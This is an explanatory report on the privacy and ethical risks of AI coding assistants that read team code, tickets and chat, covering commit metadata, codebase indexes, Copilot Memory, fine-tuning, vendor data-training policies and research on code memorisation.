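# Privacy and ethical risks of AI tools that learn from team code repositories and monitor developer activity

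## What do these tools do, and what does a code repository reveal about the people who write it?

AI coding tools are programs that use a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code, to suggest, write or review software. A programmer can start a line and accept the tool's completion, ask a question in a chat window, or hand over a whole task and look at the result later. The tools work better when they can read a team's existing code, and better still when they can read why the team wrote it that way. Much of that explanation is in review comments, task lists and chat.

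Those records also describe people, because they contain names, times and opinions about colleagues' work. An employer can turn them into figures about each team member. Some vendors supply both the assistant and the figures. GitHub, which hosts code for software teams, sells an assistant called Copilot and gives its customers usage reports on individual users. The privacy and ethical questions about these tools mostly arise from this overlap between assisting developers and measuring them.

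### What a team's records hold

A repository stores a project's code and the full history of changes to it. Many teams manage theirs with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Each recorded change is called a commit. According to Git's documentation, a commit contains a snapshot of all the project's files, a link to the previous commit, a message, and the names of the author and the committer (the person who entered the change, often the author), with a time for each person. The documentation's example, a commit by a fictional Maya, includes her name, her email address and a timestamp that converts to 15:17 on 29 September 2025, in a time zone four hours behind UTC. One commit is therefore enough to show who worked, when, and very roughly where in the world.

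Git also never alters a commit after its creation, so a programmer who "amends" one makes a new commit. The old version can disappear once nothing in the repository leads to it. But if colleagues have already built on a mistake, it normally stays in the history under its author's name, and the correction appears later as a separate commit. GitHub also uses the email address in each commit to connect it to a user account, as GitHub's *Setting your commit email address* explains.

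A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of commits into the team's shared version of the code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page with a conversation, comments on specific lines, a timeline of activity and the results of automated tests. Pull requests are meant to catch errors before they reach the main version, but they also leave a dated record of what colleagues thought of someone's work.

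Tickets and team chat are usually stored outside the repository. A ticket is an entry in a tracking program such as Jira that describes a bug or task and shows who has taken it on. In team chat, people settle what the ticket left vague and talk about everything else. The coding assistant adds a newer kind of record called interaction data, which consists of the prompts a developer types, the assistant's suggestions, the edits the developer accepts and the surrounding code. The software may also send automatic usage records, called telemetry, to its maker or an administrator.

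| Record | What it can show about a person |
|---|---|
| Commit | Name, email address, time and time zone, the exact lines changed, a message in the author's own words |
| Pull request | Who proposed the change and who reviewed it, criticism of particular lines, failed tests, time taken to reply |
| Ticket | Who reported a problem, who took it on, how long it stayed open |
| Team chat | Names, times, tone, delays in answering, remarks about health, family or colleagues |
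| Coding assistant | Prompts, accepted and rejected suggestions, days of use, features used |

Names also turn up in less obvious places. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, describes a collection of 4,687 company repositories, with more than three million commits, that the firm Fermatix AI licenses to outside users. Before release, the firm searches each repository for author names and addresses, people's names in comments and commit messages, passwords and access keys, internal server addresses, client names and project codenames. Names in free text are harder to remove than those in the author field. Savenkov concedes that the search of old file versions can miss them, because running the name-recognition model on every past version of every file would take too much computing time.

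A single record may show little, but records are easy to combine. *Large-Scale-Exploit of GitHub Repository Metadata and Preventive Measures* (2019) describes how anyone can copy public repositories, collect the email addresses in their commits and merge the results into a database of personal profiles. Each profile lists a person's name, the addresses they used and the projects they contributed to. The paper presents this as a phishing risk. Inside a company, an administrator may already have access to the code, tickets and chat, and could combine them without an exploit.

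Researchers have been linking such records for years, in a field called mining software repositories. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories*, a chapter by Codabux, Fard and colleagues (2025), describes a standard procedure for tracing bugs. Researchers find commits that repair something by searching their messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash". An algorithm then searches the history of the repaired lines for the earlier commit that introduced the fault. The chapter's running example is a study that aimed to warn developers about risky changes as they submit them. Its prediction model used 14 measures of each change, some of them about the developer's experience. The study was about defects, but every commit has an author, so a list of faulty commits can easily be turned into a list of the people who wrote them. The chapter also covers the time teams take to resolve issues, and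 sentiment analysis, which classifies text such as developers' discussions as positive, negative or neutral.

Developers can also be blamed for flaws in code they didn't write. Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra (2022), in *Should I Get Involved?*, imagine researchers who publish a project's name next to its security flaws. Readers could then conclude that everyone on the project is careless about security, when only a few contributors wrote the flawed code, leaving the others "guilty by association". The example is hypothetical and concerns academic research on open-source projects, and the paper includes no count of actual cases, but a manager who looks at one figure for a whole team could make the same mistake.

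### Reading, storing, training and measuring

People often say that an AI tool "learns from" a team's code. The phrase can cover four different activities, and they carry different risks.

The simplest thing these tools do is read code to answer a request. The assistant sends some files to the model along with the developer's question, and the model produces an answer. This doesn't change the model, but the vendor may keep a copy of the data.

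A tool stores knowledge of a project when it keeps information outside the model for later use. This may be a codebase index, a searchable store made from the repository, or a repository memory, a set of facts about the project that the assistant writes down and reuses in later sessions. Someone with the right access can in principle inspect, correct or delete what is stored.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen data, which changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Savenkov reports a small example in which a code model with 3 billion parameters was trained on about 258,000 files from company repositories, in one pass on a single graphics card. In 60% of the files, the training procedure cut a stretch out of the middle, and the model had to rebuild it from the text on either side. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell modestly from 0.908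 to 0.862 on repositories kept out of the training. What the model learned from the files is spread across its parameters, with no separate entry for any one file or author.

Measuring a person means attaching a count or score to their name. A program that adds up each developer's merged pull requests does this without any machine learning.

People confuse these things largely because one product can do several of them at once. Copilot answers questions about code, and GitHub draws its usage reports from telemetry that the same software sends from the developer's editor. So a vendor that promises not to train on a customer's code has answered only one question out of four. The promise doesn't cover what the vendor stores or what the customer's own managers can look up.

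### Personal data, profiling and function creep

The most widely used terms for the risks to individuals come from European law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The author line of a commit clearly fits this definition. So does a reviewer's remark that a change is careless, even if it names no one, because the page shows who made the change. The European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”* confirms that separate pieces of information count as personal data when together they can identify someone.

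The GDPR calls replacing names with codes pseudonymisation, and the Commission still treats the result as personal data for as long as it can be used to re-identify someone. Savenkov's collection replaces each author's name with the same code throughout, so all of that person's commits stay together. The definition of personal data looks stable for now. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep it in a pending reform of the EU's digital laws, though they still have to negotiate the final text.

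Profiling is narrower. The GDPR defines it as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, and lists "performance at work" as its first example. Because the processing must be automated, a program that computes a reliability score from a developer's pull requests is profiling her, but a team leader who reads one and forms an opinion of her is not. Copilot's reports are harder to classify, because GitHub automatically groups users by how they use the assistant but describes the groups as a measure of adoption. What an employer may lawfully do with any of this depends on further tests.

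Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) applies the term to criminal records that end up in automated background checks. *Change as a trace of dominant norms* (Kornweitz) gives a workplace example, in which a company installs a system to control who may enter its grounds and later uses it to track attendance. The law scholar Koops argues in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that the change is hard to notice while it happens but makes the system different in kind, which gives the people affected grounds to contest it.

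Kornweitz objects to treating new uses of data as exceptions. He argues that data systems are built for reuse, so people should expect new purposes and ask whom they harm. This applies well to repositories, because teams keep a full history partly in case someone needs it later for a reason nobody can foresee, and no list of proper uses comes with it. Still, ranking developers by that history is much further from its original purpose than looking up who wrote a function in order to ask them about it, which is close to what the history is for.

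Savenkov's collection shows how records of programmers' work can be passed on well beyond the companies where they were made. Programmers wrote this code as part of their companies' software work, in commits that run from 2012 to 2026. The companies have since licensed the repositories to Fermatix AI, which licenses them to others and owes the companies a royalty for each line of code. All the agreements are with companies, not individual developers, and each party to an agreement has to give people whatever notice the law requires. Savenkov explains that the collection preserves authorship and timestamps because some research depends on them, including studies of developer behaviour. The companies openly agreed to all this, but a programmer who left one of them in 2016 may never have heard of it.

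### Ana's pull request

In an invented example, a programmer named Ana takes on a ticket about invoices that come out a cent short. She works on it in the evening with a coding assistant, makes three commits and opens a pull request at 23:10. The next morning her colleague Jonas criticises it, writing that she rounded each invoice line before adding up the total, the same error she made in March, and that there is no test. Ana answers in the team chat that she was in a hurry because her son is ill. They agree on a fix, and she merges it after lunch.

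A codebase index would store the corrected function as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a later question about invoice totals retrieves it. A repository memory would store a short note telling future sessions to add up the invoice first, round once and write a test. A usage dashboard would show that Ana used the assistant that day, how many of its suggestions she accepted, how many lines they added, and perhaps that she merged a pull request. A scoring model would combine the late hour, the repeated error, the delay before her reply and the tone of the chat into a reliability score for Ana.

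The same records that help the team also expose Ana. Jonas's comment is probably the most useful part of the exchange for an assistant, because it explains a rule that the faulty code could not show. It is also the most damaging part of the record for Ana. If the team deletes it, the next programmer may repeat the error. Names seem easier to give up, since the index would find the rounding function just as well without hers. But the team also uses names to find out who understands the invoice code, and times to see which of two conflicting decisions came later.

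The memory note shows that a tool can sometimes keep a lesson without recording whom it came from. A reliability score can't do that because it measures a person. The score can also easily be wrong, because a commit at 23:10 looks the same whether Ana was dedicated, disorganised or looking after a sick child. The explanation is in the chat, so to make the score fairer, her employer would have to read more of what she writes.

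## How do the tools learn from a team's code and conversations?

The rule Ana learned about rounding invoices could reach the next programmer in four ways. The assistant could read the corrected file when someone asks about invoices, find it through an index, use a saved note about it, or run on a model the company had trained on its own code. These methods differ most in how long they retain the information. Text in a prompt may be gone once the model has answered, but a trained model keeps what it learned for as long as anyone uses it.

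### Reading files into the prompt

Unless a company has trained it on private code, a language model can use only the parts of that code that the assistant includes in the prompt, the text sent to the model with each request. The assistant uses search tools to find those parts. *How Copilot understands your workspace*, a page in the manual for Microsoft's VS Code editor, gives the example of a request to add error handling to a payment service. Copilot's agent might search for payment code by meaning, look for existing error handling by exact text, trace which other functions call the payment functions, and read the relevant files before changing anything. If the project is small, the agent can read all of it.

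Besides the files the agent opens, the prompt includes every match from a text search, even when the agent never reads the rest of the file. Copilot's searches skip files on Git's ignore list, unless the developer has the file open or has selected text in it.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, also sends code when the user hasn't asked a question. According to *安全*, the Chinese edition of Cursor's security page, the editor sends a request at every keystroke to suggest completions, and it may send others in the background to look for bugs. A request usually contains recently viewed files, the conversation so far and related pieces of code. It goes first to Cursor's servers and then to a company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Requests from customers who pay for their own OpenAI access also go through Cursor's servers, because Cursor assembles the prompt there.

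This process doesn't require a lasting copy, so how long a vendor keeps one depends on its terms. Cursor's privacy mode, on by default for team members, bars model providers from keeping the code or training on it. Deleting a Cursor account also deletes the data tied to it, though backups can last another 30 days.

Keeping a particular file out of prompts altogether is harder. Cursor lets a team list files that the assistant should not open, but a Cursor staff member confirmed in the forum thread *Delete index button disappeared* that terminal commands and connected outside tools can still read them.

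### Building a codebase index

Searching for exact text fails when a programmer doesn't know which words the code uses. A codebase index stores the meaning of each piece of code as an embedding, so a question can match a function even if they share no words. Cursor stopped building these indexes in mid-2026, but it had described the process in unusual detail.

It began by splitting the code into chunks. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* describes these as meaningful units, such as a function or a class, so Ana's invoice function was probably one chunk. According to Kael's Lab's technical notes, *How Cursor's Code Embedding Pipeline Works*, the software parsed each file into its grammatical parts and grouped neighbouring parts until they reached a size limit. The cuts therefore fell between functions or statements, never in the middle of a line.

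Cursor's servers then computed an embedding for each chunk, using a model the company had trained. According to Kael's Lab, the model was trained on records of earlier sessions in which agents had searched for code, and a language model ranked what would have helped most at each step.

Cursor stored the embeddings in a database run by Turbopuffer on Google's servers in the United States, along with a scrambled file path and the line numbers for each chunk. Cursor held the code itself in memory while computing the embeddings and then discarded it, although researchers have shown that text can sometimes be recovered from embeddings.

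To keep the index up to date, Cursor compared hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes whenever the file does. The editor computed a hash for every file, then one for each folder from the hashes inside it, and so on up to a single hash for the whole project, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Every few minutes, Cursor compared the editor's tree with the server's copy. If the top hashes matched, nothing had changed. Otherwise, it followed only the branches whose hashes differed and uploaded the changed files it found.

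Suppose a colleague of Ana's asks where the program rounds invoice totals. Cursor turns the question into an embedding and searches for the closest stored embeddings. The database returns scrambled paths and line numbers. The editor decodes them, reads those lines from the colleague's disk and sends them to the server, which adds them to the prompt.

Indexing each team member's code separately was wasteful because copies of a codebase within a team are 92% identical on average, according to The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds*. In January 2026 Cursor announced that it had cut the wait for a first search on the largest repositories "from hours to seconds" by reusing a teammate's index. A new user's editor computed a summary of its hash tree, designed so that similar codebases produced similar summaries. The server used this summary to find a close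 match within the team, copied that index as a starting point, and corrected the differences in the background.

A copied index could cover files that the newcomer had no right to see, so the server checked each result against the newcomer's own hash tree and dropped any without a match. Nobody can compute a file's hash without its contents, so a matching hash is good evidence that the newcomer already has the file.

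The widely reported drop from four hours to 21 seconds belongs to the slowest 1% of cases. Kael's Lab also gives the times for more ordinary ones:

| Wait before the first search | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Half of cases took no longer than | 7.87 seconds | 0.525 seconds |
| Nine in ten took no longer than | about 2 minutes 49 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| All but the slowest 1% took no longer than | about 4 hours | 21 seconds |

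Cursor deleted an index after six weeks without activity, and users could delete one themselves from the settings.

Cursor found at the time that its agent answered questions about a codebase 12.5% more accurately when it used the index of embeddings alongside exact-text search, rather than exact-text search alone. The gain ranged from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model, according to Kael's Lab. The effects on finished work were much smaller. Users sent 2.2% fewer dissatisfied follow-up requests, and on projects with at least 1,000 files, 2.6% more of the agent's code stayed in place.

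Better models then removed much of the reason for the index. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, dates the removal of the section on indexing and embeddings to 8 July. On Cursor's forum, Alphayellowcat, in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, suggested that combining a lasting index with live searching might work best. Staff replied that models had become so good at exact-text search that the older method no longer helped meaningfully. Another user objected that someone asking about a concept may not have a word to search for. Staff answered that the agent now tries several likely words at once.

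Cursor now keeps its index of a customer's code on the programmer's machine, in a folder inside the repository's Git directory, and deleting the folder deletes the index. This index replaces embeddings of the code, which Cursor no longer computes or keeps on its servers. The change improves privacy because the vendor no longer holds a searchable representation of the whole codebase. However, the passages the agent finds still leave the machine because the model runs elsewhere.

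GitHub still builds indexes on its own servers and reports that a newer embedding model improved retrieval quality by 37.6%. According to *Indexing repositories for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub indexes a repository automatically when someone starts a Copilot Chat conversation about it. The first index takes up to a minute for a large repository, and later updates take seconds. GitHub says it does not train models on the indexed code. Copilot can also upload code stored outside GitHub to make it searchable, but on company plans an owner must first allow this. If an organisation excludes files from Copilot, GitHub filters them out before search results reach the chat. The page gives no expiry date for an index and no way to delete one.

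GitLab, a competitor, also waits until someone searches before it indexes a project's code. partiaga (2026), in *Semantic Code Search Ad-hoc Indexing*, attributes this to cost, because indexing every project would take between 39 and 118 terabytes of storage. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* adds that customers who host the AI features themselves must choose their own embedding model, which gives them more say over where their code goes. On either service, one person's question can trigger indexing of code the whole team wrote.

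### Writing repository memories

Unlike an index, which contains only what is in the files, a repository memory contains conclusions that an assistant has drawn from them. GitHub's version, Copilot Memory, is in public preview, and GitHub describes its design in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*.

An agent saves a memory, without being asked, when it finds something likely to matter in later tasks. In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a pull request in which an experienced developer updates a version number in three files at once. It infers that the three numbers must always match and saves a record with four fields: a subject, the fact itself, citations giving the file and line of each number, and a reason (a mismatch could break the software). If a newer colleague later changes only one of the files, Copilot can point out the other two. GitHub presents this as passing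 knowledge from an experienced team member to a newer one, but the record has no field for the experienced developer's name.

When a new session starts, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt. Before relying on a memory, the agent is supposed to open the cited lines and check that they still support it. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent saves a corrected version. GitHub tested this by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and the agents consistently found the contradictions. The check suits claims about code, which can be compared with specific lines, but it would be much less useful for a remark about a person.

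Copilot Memory stores repository facts and user preferences, according to GitHub's *About GitHub Copilot Memory*. Repository facts include coding conventions and build commands. Copilot creates them only in response to activity by people with write access, but they are available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository. User preferences record how one person likes to work, such as their communication style or Git habits, and carry over between repositories. Copilot can infer these preferences without the user stating them, and it may store the user's own words as evidence.

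On company plans, administrators can export or delete the Copilot Memory preferences of one named user or of everyone, as GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise* explains. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* describes a preference as "visible only to you," which holds among colleagues but not for administrators. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) gives auditing as the purpose of the export. On these plans the feature is off until an administrator enables it. It is then on for every user who doesn't opt out, and the company's audit log records each opt-out. For individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers, it is on by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*.

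GitHub deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. That period can restart each time Copilot checks a memory and uses it, so one it uses regularly may last indefinitely. Users can delete their own preferences, and repository owners can delete facts. Telling the assistant to forget something only votes the memory down. For permanent deletion, VS Code's guide to memory directs users to the GitHub settings. Switching the feature off for a repository stops Copilot from reading or adding facts but leaves the existing ones in storage.

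VS Code also has an experimental option that stores repository memories in a file inside the project. GitHub's memory settings and company policies don't apply to that file, and an agent can include it in a commit. A note about a colleague could then enter the repository's history and remain there even after someone deletes the file.

GitHub measured the benefit of memory in two A/B tests, which compared users with and without it. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. For automated code review, 77% of the feedback on Copilot's comments was positive with memories, against 75% without. GitHub gives p-values below 0.00001 for both, so differences this large would be very unlikely if memory had no effect. It doesn't say how many developers or pull requests the tests included.

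The merge rate measures how often people accepted the agent's work. GitHub concludes that developers save time, which is plausible, but the test didn't time anyone or count the faults found after merging. The two-point rise in positive feedback is small, even if it is statistically significant. A separate trial on past pull requests also found modest improvements. Precision, the share of Copilot's review comments that were correct, rose by 3%, and recall, the share of real problems it caught, rose by 4%.

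These tests matter for privacy because the agents did better work even though the stored memories had no author field. The memories contained facts about repositories, with citations to code.

### Fine-tuning on a company's code

Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself. The company or its vendor stores the altered parameters, and often the training files, for as long as it uses the model.

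Cursor's server could drop a search result if the user didn't have the file. A fine-tuned model can't filter by file this way because it keeps no separate entry for each one. As a result, anyone allowed to use the model may get suggestions shaped by code they were never allowed to open.

In practice, a company can remove what a model learned from unwanted files only by deleting the model or training a new one without those files. Under Cursor's terms, when a customer who has let it train on their data deletes their account, Cursor leaves the data out of future models but does not immediately retrain existing ones.

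A fine-tuned model also falls behind the code. An index picks up Ana's correction within minutes, but a model trained the week before may keep suggesting her original rounding error until someone retrains it. *GitHub Copilot for Your Codebase*, a retrospective on a concluded project by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes how retrieval became a standard part of systems built on language models. Retrieval means fetching relevant text and adding it to the prompt, as an index does.

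There is little evidence that a single team benefits from fine-tuning a model on its own code. Savenkov's experiment measured only whether some companies' code helps a model predict other companies' code. A team deciding whether to fine-tune would want to know how much better the model would handle its own repository, and whether an index would work as well.

### Bringing in tickets and chat

Assistants reach tickets and team chat through connectors, which let them search or read another service with a user's permission. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. VS Code's manual, for instance, recommends GitHub's MCP server to users who want an agent to search or manage issues, GitHub's name for tickets.

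Tickets are also getting their own indexes. GitHub's *Semantic issue search in Copilot Chat* (2026) introduced one that finds related issues even when they are worded differently. GitLab's *Semantic Search* describes a system that developers can extend to other material, such as merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Indexing merge requests could make years of review comments searchable by meaning.

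Users can give the assistant access to chat by adding it themselves. When GitHub (2026) announced changes to its Copilot app in October, it suggested that users give a project the context it needs, such as repositories, design meeting notes or threads from Slack, a team chat service. Copilot then runs as many agents on the project as the work requires. On the same day, GitHub (2026) announced new connectors to other services for Copilot in VS Code.

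If Jonas attached the Slack thread about the invoice bug to give the assistant the agreed fix, the assistant would also receive Ana's remark that her son was ill. Ana might never know that he had shared it, and deleting her message from Slack afterwards wouldn't by itself remove the assistant's copy.

How long the text is kept then depends on the product that received it. According to its entry in Slack's app directory, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, stores customer data with Amazon in the United States. It removes or anonymises the data when a customer closes its account or requests deletion, unless it has a legal duty or a "compelling legitimate interest" in keeping it. For a company workspace, the customer is normally the employer, so an employee may have to ask the employer to request deletion.

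Chat reveals more about people than code does, largely because people use it to explain absences, complain about deadlines and make jokes, while code contains little that is personal outside names and comments. A long thread can also show who gives way to whom in an argument. It may include messages from designers, support staff or clients who have never used a coding assistant and so have no settings in it to change.

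Chat is also less reliable as a source of rules. Someone may suggest a fix and withdraw it two hours later, or agree in a meeting to something that isn't in the thread. An assistant can check a claim about a version number against the files, but it may have only more conversation to check a claim about what the team meant.

### Which mechanisms need to know who wrote something?

A model can read a function and extend it correctly without the author's name. VS Code's manual treats "who contributed to this file?" as a question outside the code and tells users to set up other tools to answer it. When a task does need a name, a tool can look it up in Git then, so it doesn't need to store names with every piece of code.

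An index can also work without recording authors. Cursor's old index covered part of the Git history, but the only data the company listed as stored from that history were commit identifiers, the links between commits and scrambled file names. Commit messages were left out. The server did have to check which files the person searching already had, but a vendor can check that access without any record of who wrote the files.

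Copilot's repository facts work in a similar way. GitHub has to identify the user whose activity produces a fact to check that they have write access, but the fact is still useful later without the user's name. User preferences have to stay linked to a user, because otherwise Copilot couldn't apply them to the right person's sessions.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a team's conventions without using developers' names. But if a former employee asked the company to leave their work out of the next model, the company would need a record of which lines that person wrote.

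Conversations are the hardest material to anonymize. "I'll change it" means little unless the reader knows who wrote it, and an objection from the person who maintains the invoice code should probably count for more than a guess from someone who rarely works on it. If each name were replaced with a consistent label, readers could often still follow the argument, but colleagues could recognize a speaker from what they wrote.

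## What happens to code and prompts once a vendor has them?

The contract mainly determines what the vendor and the company that runs the model may do with a prompt containing a team's code. Two developers using the same assistant on the same file can be subject to quite different terms if one has a personal subscription and the other has an account through work.

### GitHub's change of April 2026

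GitHub used to promise individual Copilot subscribers that it would not train AI models on their prompts, Copilot's suggestions or their code snippets. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, described the promise in a lesson for Copilot users, *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals*. GitHub had fixed the training setting at "off", so subscribers couldn't opt in. They could only choose whether GitHub collected their snippets for "product improvements".

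*Copilot's April 24 Data Policy* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026) reports that GitHub announced a new policy on 25 March 2026. Since 24 April, GitHub may train its models on interaction data from Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts unless the user opts out. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also lists Max, a newer individual plan. Business and Enterprise accounts are exempt, and GitHub's agreements with those customers rule out training on their data.

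The data includes prompts, suggestions, the surrounding code, comments and documentation, file names, repository structure, chat with the assistant, ratings of its suggestions, and how the developer moves around the project. Some of this describes how the developer works as much as what the code does.

GitHub's reason for using subscribers' data is that real use makes better training material. It built its first models from public data and hand-made code samples, then spent a year adding interaction data from Microsoft employees. Developers accepted more of the new models' suggestions in several programming languages, but GitHub gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how much data from outside subscribers would help.

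Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, users keep ownership of their prompts and code but license GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, to train on them. GitHub won't share the data with outside model providers for their own training. An opt-out also applies to the affiliates, and people who had already refused data collection for product improvements remain opted out.

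Opting out stops only future collection. Users can ask GitHub to delete their data, but that wouldn't undo training already done. GitHub also filters out sensitive data and removes identifying details "when possible". Those steps may protect a developer's name, but they do much less to protect an employer's secret algorithm.

### Private code "at rest" and in use

GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copy stored on its servers. When a developer uses Copilot, it sends passages from the same files to a model. Those passages count as interaction data, which the promise does not cover. GitHub acknowledges that it chose the phrase "at rest" deliberately to make this distinction.

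Suppose Ana uses a personal Copilot Pro account to ask why her invoices are a cent short. The prompt would probably contain her rounding function and some surrounding code. Unless she had opted out, GitHub could train on that prompt without opening the stored repository. One question reveals little, but a developer who uses the assistant all day could send it a good part of a project within months.

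GitHub also excludes interaction data from "enterprise-owned repositories", apparently whichever plan the developer uses. This should at least partly cover an employee with a personal account when the employer keeps its code in an enterprise account on GitHub. It's less clear what happens when the company hosts its code elsewhere, or when the employee works on a copy in a personal repository.

Each subscriber also controls their own training setting, even though the code belongs to the company and colleagues may have written much of it. If Ana leaves the setting on, the vendor can train on Jonas's code and comments as well as hers, and he has no setting that would stop it.

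Some employers have set their own rules. Washington State University approves Copilot for its code only through licences that it manages. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids using personal plans on institutional code unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval in advance. However, an employer may find it hard to check which account someone used on a home computer.

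### How long the vendor keeps a conversation

In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge Copilot Chat on its website and mobile app with its cloud agent, no earlier than 28 September. GitHub would then keep chats there for the life of the account, rather than deleting them after 28 days as it had before.

GitHub planned to turn the merged product on by default and asked business administrators to review the setting before the launch. Anyone who opted out would lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app. A company can therefore have a firm promise against training while GitHub still stores years of its developers' questions, including the basic ones a junior programmer asked in her first week, which would still be there when she applied for promotion.

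### Cursor and Anthropic

Cursor has a single setting, Privacy Mode, that bars Cursor from training on code and prompts and bars model providers from storing or training on them. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* lists an exception for prompts that trigger a provider's abuse detectors. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that administrators on team plans can prevent members from turning the setting off.

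With Privacy Mode off, Cursor's terms allow it to store and train on "codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets" and other code data, according to wording recorded in September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. GitHub's terms distinguish stored repositories from code in use, but the quoted passage from Cursor's terms does not. In May 2025, only about half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on, according to a company figure that Willison (2025) reported in *11th May 2025*.

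Cursor's page has also become less informative. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 29 August the company removed two statements about indexing. One was that code used for computing embeddings ceased to exist after each request, and the other was that Cursor might store embeddings, hashes and file names. ConductAtlas rates the change as negative for users. Cursor may have just been removing outdated text, since it had stopped building those indexes by then, but former users now have less information about what happened to their old indexes.

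Anthropic, whose Claude models many programmers use, made a similar change before GitHub did. In August 2025 it changed its consumer terms to allow training on chats and coding sessions unless the user opted out. The change did not affect commercial customers. GitHub, Cursor and Anthropic all give companies more protection than individuals, so a developer who pays for her own tool may have the weaker terms.

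### A privacy scorecard for coding assistants

AL-Maamari (2025) tried to score such terms in *Can You Trust Your Copilot?*, which compared five assistants using legal documents, business contracts, technical manuals and outside evidence such as audit reports, all from mid-2025. A legal expert and a data protection officer reviewed 14 criteria and divided 100 points among three categories according to the risk they saw in each.

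| Category | Weight | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | 42.5% | Anonymised training data, access by role, encryption, filtering of secrets and personal data, outside audits |
| Data governance and legal compliance | 32.5% | Public data-processing agreement, explicit consent to training, clear storage location, ownership rights, easy requests about one's own data |
| Transparency and user control | 25% | Detailed opt-outs, openness about telemetry, stated retention periods, public documentation of the model |

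Each assistant received 0, 1 or 2 for every criterion. AL-Maamari converted these marks into a score for each category and added up the weighted scores. Google Gemini came first with 89.25 out of 100, followed by Anthropic Claude with 81.88, GitHub Copilot with 78.75, Amazon Q Developer with 72.38 and OpenAI's GPT models with 68.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Explicit consent to training is one of five criteria in a category worth 32.5 points, so it can change a total by at most 6.5 points. Gemini could so come first even though Google, like every vendor in the study except Anthropic, trained on data from free or consumer accounts unless people opted out. A company that cared mainly about training would need to look at the individual marks rather than the total.

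AL-Maamari's ranking is probably less useful than the finding that four of the five vendors left it to users to keep passwords, access keys and personal details out of their prompts. One vendor warned people in its policy not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Users will find that advice hard to follow when an agent chooses which files to read. The study also found that a court order required OpenAI to retain data, contrary to its assurances to users about deletion.

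AL-Maamari scored written policies and did not test the software or inspect any vendor's systems, and only two experts set the weights. Some of the findings are also out of date. The study describes Claude as the only assistant that asked before training, which stopped being true within months. It also counts Copilot among the services that trained by default, whereas Microsoft's lesson described training as off. AL-Maamari may have meant the separate setting for product improvements, but the disagreement shows that even a careful reader can easily misread these documents.

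### Two cases of code leaving a company's control

Samsung banned ChatGPT after employees leaked confidential code by pasting it into the chatbot, an episode AL-Maamari cites as a reason for the scorecard. Pasting the code sent it to OpenAI, so it had left Samsung's control whether or not OpenAI trained on it or another customer saw it.

In a smaller case, a Cursor user asked on the company's forum how to clean up after working with Privacy Mode disabled. In the thread, *Has anybody had to try to cleanup after having privacy mode disabled?*, Cursor replied that the code was not publicly accessible and that its servers held only the index, not the code itself. But Cursor could not guarantee that the model providers had kept nothing, because its data retention agreements with them depended on Privacy Mode.

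In both cases, the company could no longer say who had a copy of its code, though neither case shows that private code was shown to a stranger. A company can replace a password contained in the code, but it can't replace a trading algorithm or a colleague's name in a comment.

### Memorisation

A model trained on a team's code can expose it to strangers by reproducing parts of it, which researchers call memorisation. To measure this, they give the model the opening of a passage from its training data and compare its continuation with the original. A match doesn't prove memorisation, because much code is so predictable that a good model could write it without having seen that file.

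Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Imperial College London, tested for memorisation by comparing pairs of models in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. One model in each pair had trained on the code in question, and the other was an earlier or related version without that round of training. A function counted as memorised only if the first model reproduced it and the second did not. The researchers tested four open models on code in five programming languages. They selected functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules, that an owner might want to protect.

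The models reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of these functions almost word for word. The team then looked for functions that the models had rewritten in different wording but with the same behaviour. An AI agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten test inputs and counted them as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. By this measure, the models had memorised another 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions.

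In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model trained on it wrote a function with a different structure but the same values, which matched the original's results in 80% of the tests. The comparison model invented unrelated logic and matched in none. A search for copied text would have missed this, and would have missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour the largest model reproduced. A vendor that blocks only close textual matches could therefore fail to block a company's logic.

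Some of the matches could come from skill rather than copying, because the models that had seen the functions had also trained on other new material, which may have made them better programmers in general. The comparison could also miss some copying, because a small bug can make a copied function fail the test.

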